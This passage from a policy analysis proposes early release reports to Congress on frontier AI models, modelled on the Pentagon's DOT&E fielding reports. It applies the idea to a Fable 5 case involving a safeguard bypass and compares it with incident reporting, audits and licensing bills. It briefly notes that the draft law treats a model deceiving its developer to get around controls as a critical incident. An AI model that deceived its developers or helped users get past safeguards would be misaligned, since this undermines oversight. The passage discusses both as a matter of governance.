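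| Who tells the author | Nobody has to | The developer, by the day the use starts |
| Author | The Director | The head of CAISI, with legal protections like the Director's |
| Recipients | The Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees | The Secretary of Commerce and the commerce committees of both Houses, with a classified annex where needed |
| Content | Opinions on the test and on the system | The status of each planned test, an opinion on each risk tested, the limits of the evidence and the date of the next report |
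| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Ten working days after use starts, and two after any serious finding |
| Published weights | No equivalent | Notice 30 days before publication, with the report due before the 30 days end |
| If the report is late | The weapon stays in use | The release stands, and CAISI must explain the delay to the committees |
| Public summary | None required | Within 30 days of release, without details that would help an attacker |

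If CAISI has not approved a test plan, every release of the model would count as early. This would give the developer a reason to submit a plan, but CAISI could not block the release by refusing to approve one. The developer would face a fine for failing to give notice or for refusing access. Paragraph (5) needs no such penalty because the Director and the programme offices belong to the same department.

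Ten working days isn't long enough for much new testing, so the first report would use whatever evidence existed, and "no verdict" would be an acceptable entry. The follow-up date is meant to keep a first report from standing alone for years, as many early fielding reports have.

An early report on an AI model should also compare it with those already available. A 2017 law lets the services send Congress a comparison of a new weapon with the equipment it replaces, and DOT&E's verdict on the jammer was such a comparison. If a new model gives an amateur no more help in making a weapon than last year's models did, the case for hurried action is weaker.

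The rule for published weights is a waiting period. If CAISI had not finished its evaluation after 30 days, the developer could publish anyway, as OpenAI proposes for its pre-release evaluations. This would give the government time to seek an emergency order in an extreme case, but it would not guarantee that anyone used the time well.

Reports on internal use would go only to the Secretary and the committees, because the public has less need for a summary before the model is on sale.

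### Fable 5 as an example

Suppose this duty had been in force in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of another model, Mythos 5, and dates the government's order against foreign access to the second week of June.

On the day of release, Anthropic would have had to send CAISI its test plan with the status of each test. The plan would have had to include who had tried to break the safeguards, for how long and on which version. Evidence from Mythos 5 might have been a good guide to what Fable 5 could do, but it would have been a poor guide to Fable 5's guardrails if they differed from Mythos 5's.

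The discovery of the bypass came within days, before the ten-day report was due. The rule on serious findings would therefore have applied, and CAISI would have owed the committees a short report two working days later. Based on the public accounts, it could have contained these entries:

- **Safeguards:** not effective against at least one known method of bypassing them.
- **Earlier safeguard tests:** no verdict until CAISI knows whether the testers tried this method, and what happened if they did.
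- **Added danger:** no verdict until CAISI has compared what users can do after the bypass with what other available models already let them do.
- **Next report:** ten working days after release, which would have been before the end of June.

The report would not have prevented the release, and the government might have issued its order before the committees had read it. But the committees would have had a written account of the evidence for an order that Insurance Journal called unprecedented. They could also have asked whether the order suited the problem. A bypass works for American users as well as foreign ones, so barring foreigners reduces the number of people who can exploit the flaw but does not remove it.

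The public summary would have followed in July. It could have said whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw and which tests were still missing, without giving the method. By that month, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had described the government's approach as volatile and ad hoc.

OpenAI's next models would have triggered a report too. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Those organisations were outside users, so CAISI would have had to report on GPT-5.6 within ten working days. Congress would then have had an account of the model before the general public could use it.

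### Compared with the alternatives

Leaving the law as it is would cost nothing and avoid another set of reports, which would partly repeat those that state laws already require. But the state laws let developers leave out most of the tests they didn't do. An early release report would be useful mainly because it would fill that gap, so Congress could also solve much of the problem by requiring developers to list unfinished tests in their own reports. That would be simpler, but nobody independent would check the list.

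Incident reporting covers harm and near misses that no test predicted. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government needs mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act defines a critical incident by four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. A separate House bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These duties would be more useful than an early release report once something has gone wrong, but they wouldn't tell Congress beforehand which releases rest on little evidence.

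Independent audits can examine security and internal monitoring, which a report on one release would barely cover. The White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Kalkar and colleagues note that a California law passed in September lets the state designate independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's proposed annual audit is that it would test compliance with the company's own framework but not whether its public reports are complete. She suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator. An early release report would partly serve that purpose, and auditors could use it to decide where to look.

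Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that American brokers fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reviewing such a plan in July. Such a body could recruit experts more easily than CAISI. But if the industry funded and helped run it, the body would have the conflict of interest that led Congress to create DOT&E.

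Requiring approval before release is the only alternative that could keep a dangerous model from the public, and it matters most for models whose weights are published. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and outside evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive wants an agency that can block or withdraw models, similar to the system for inspecting aircraft. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also argues for a mandatory safety review before each new frontier model is released. The military record supports these proposals on one point, since DOT&E obtained a better test plan for the P-8A aircraft through its power over full-rate production.

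But a gate needs a standard for passing, which AI testing largely lacks, and enough staff to keep up with releases. Khan points out that in OpenAI's version, a developer could release its model whenever CAISI ran out of time, so CAISI's capacity would limit the requirement's strength. A gate also gives the government the leverage that worries the James Madison Institute.

In practice, the government already vets frontier models informally before release. The June executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 turned the scheme into licensing anyway, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees. The White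 House finished the detailed framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. A duty to report to Congress would be especially useful under this arrangement, because legislators could at least learn what the testers had found and what they had not tested.

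*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills now in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval for each release, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and public release.

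An early release report would still be useful under any of these bills unless the bill also required reporting to Congress on models released with unfinished tests. A testing requirement can have waivers, deadlines that expire and disputes over which updates count, as the Pentagon's does. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. A reporting duty could also start sooner, because CAISI already has testing agreements with developers.
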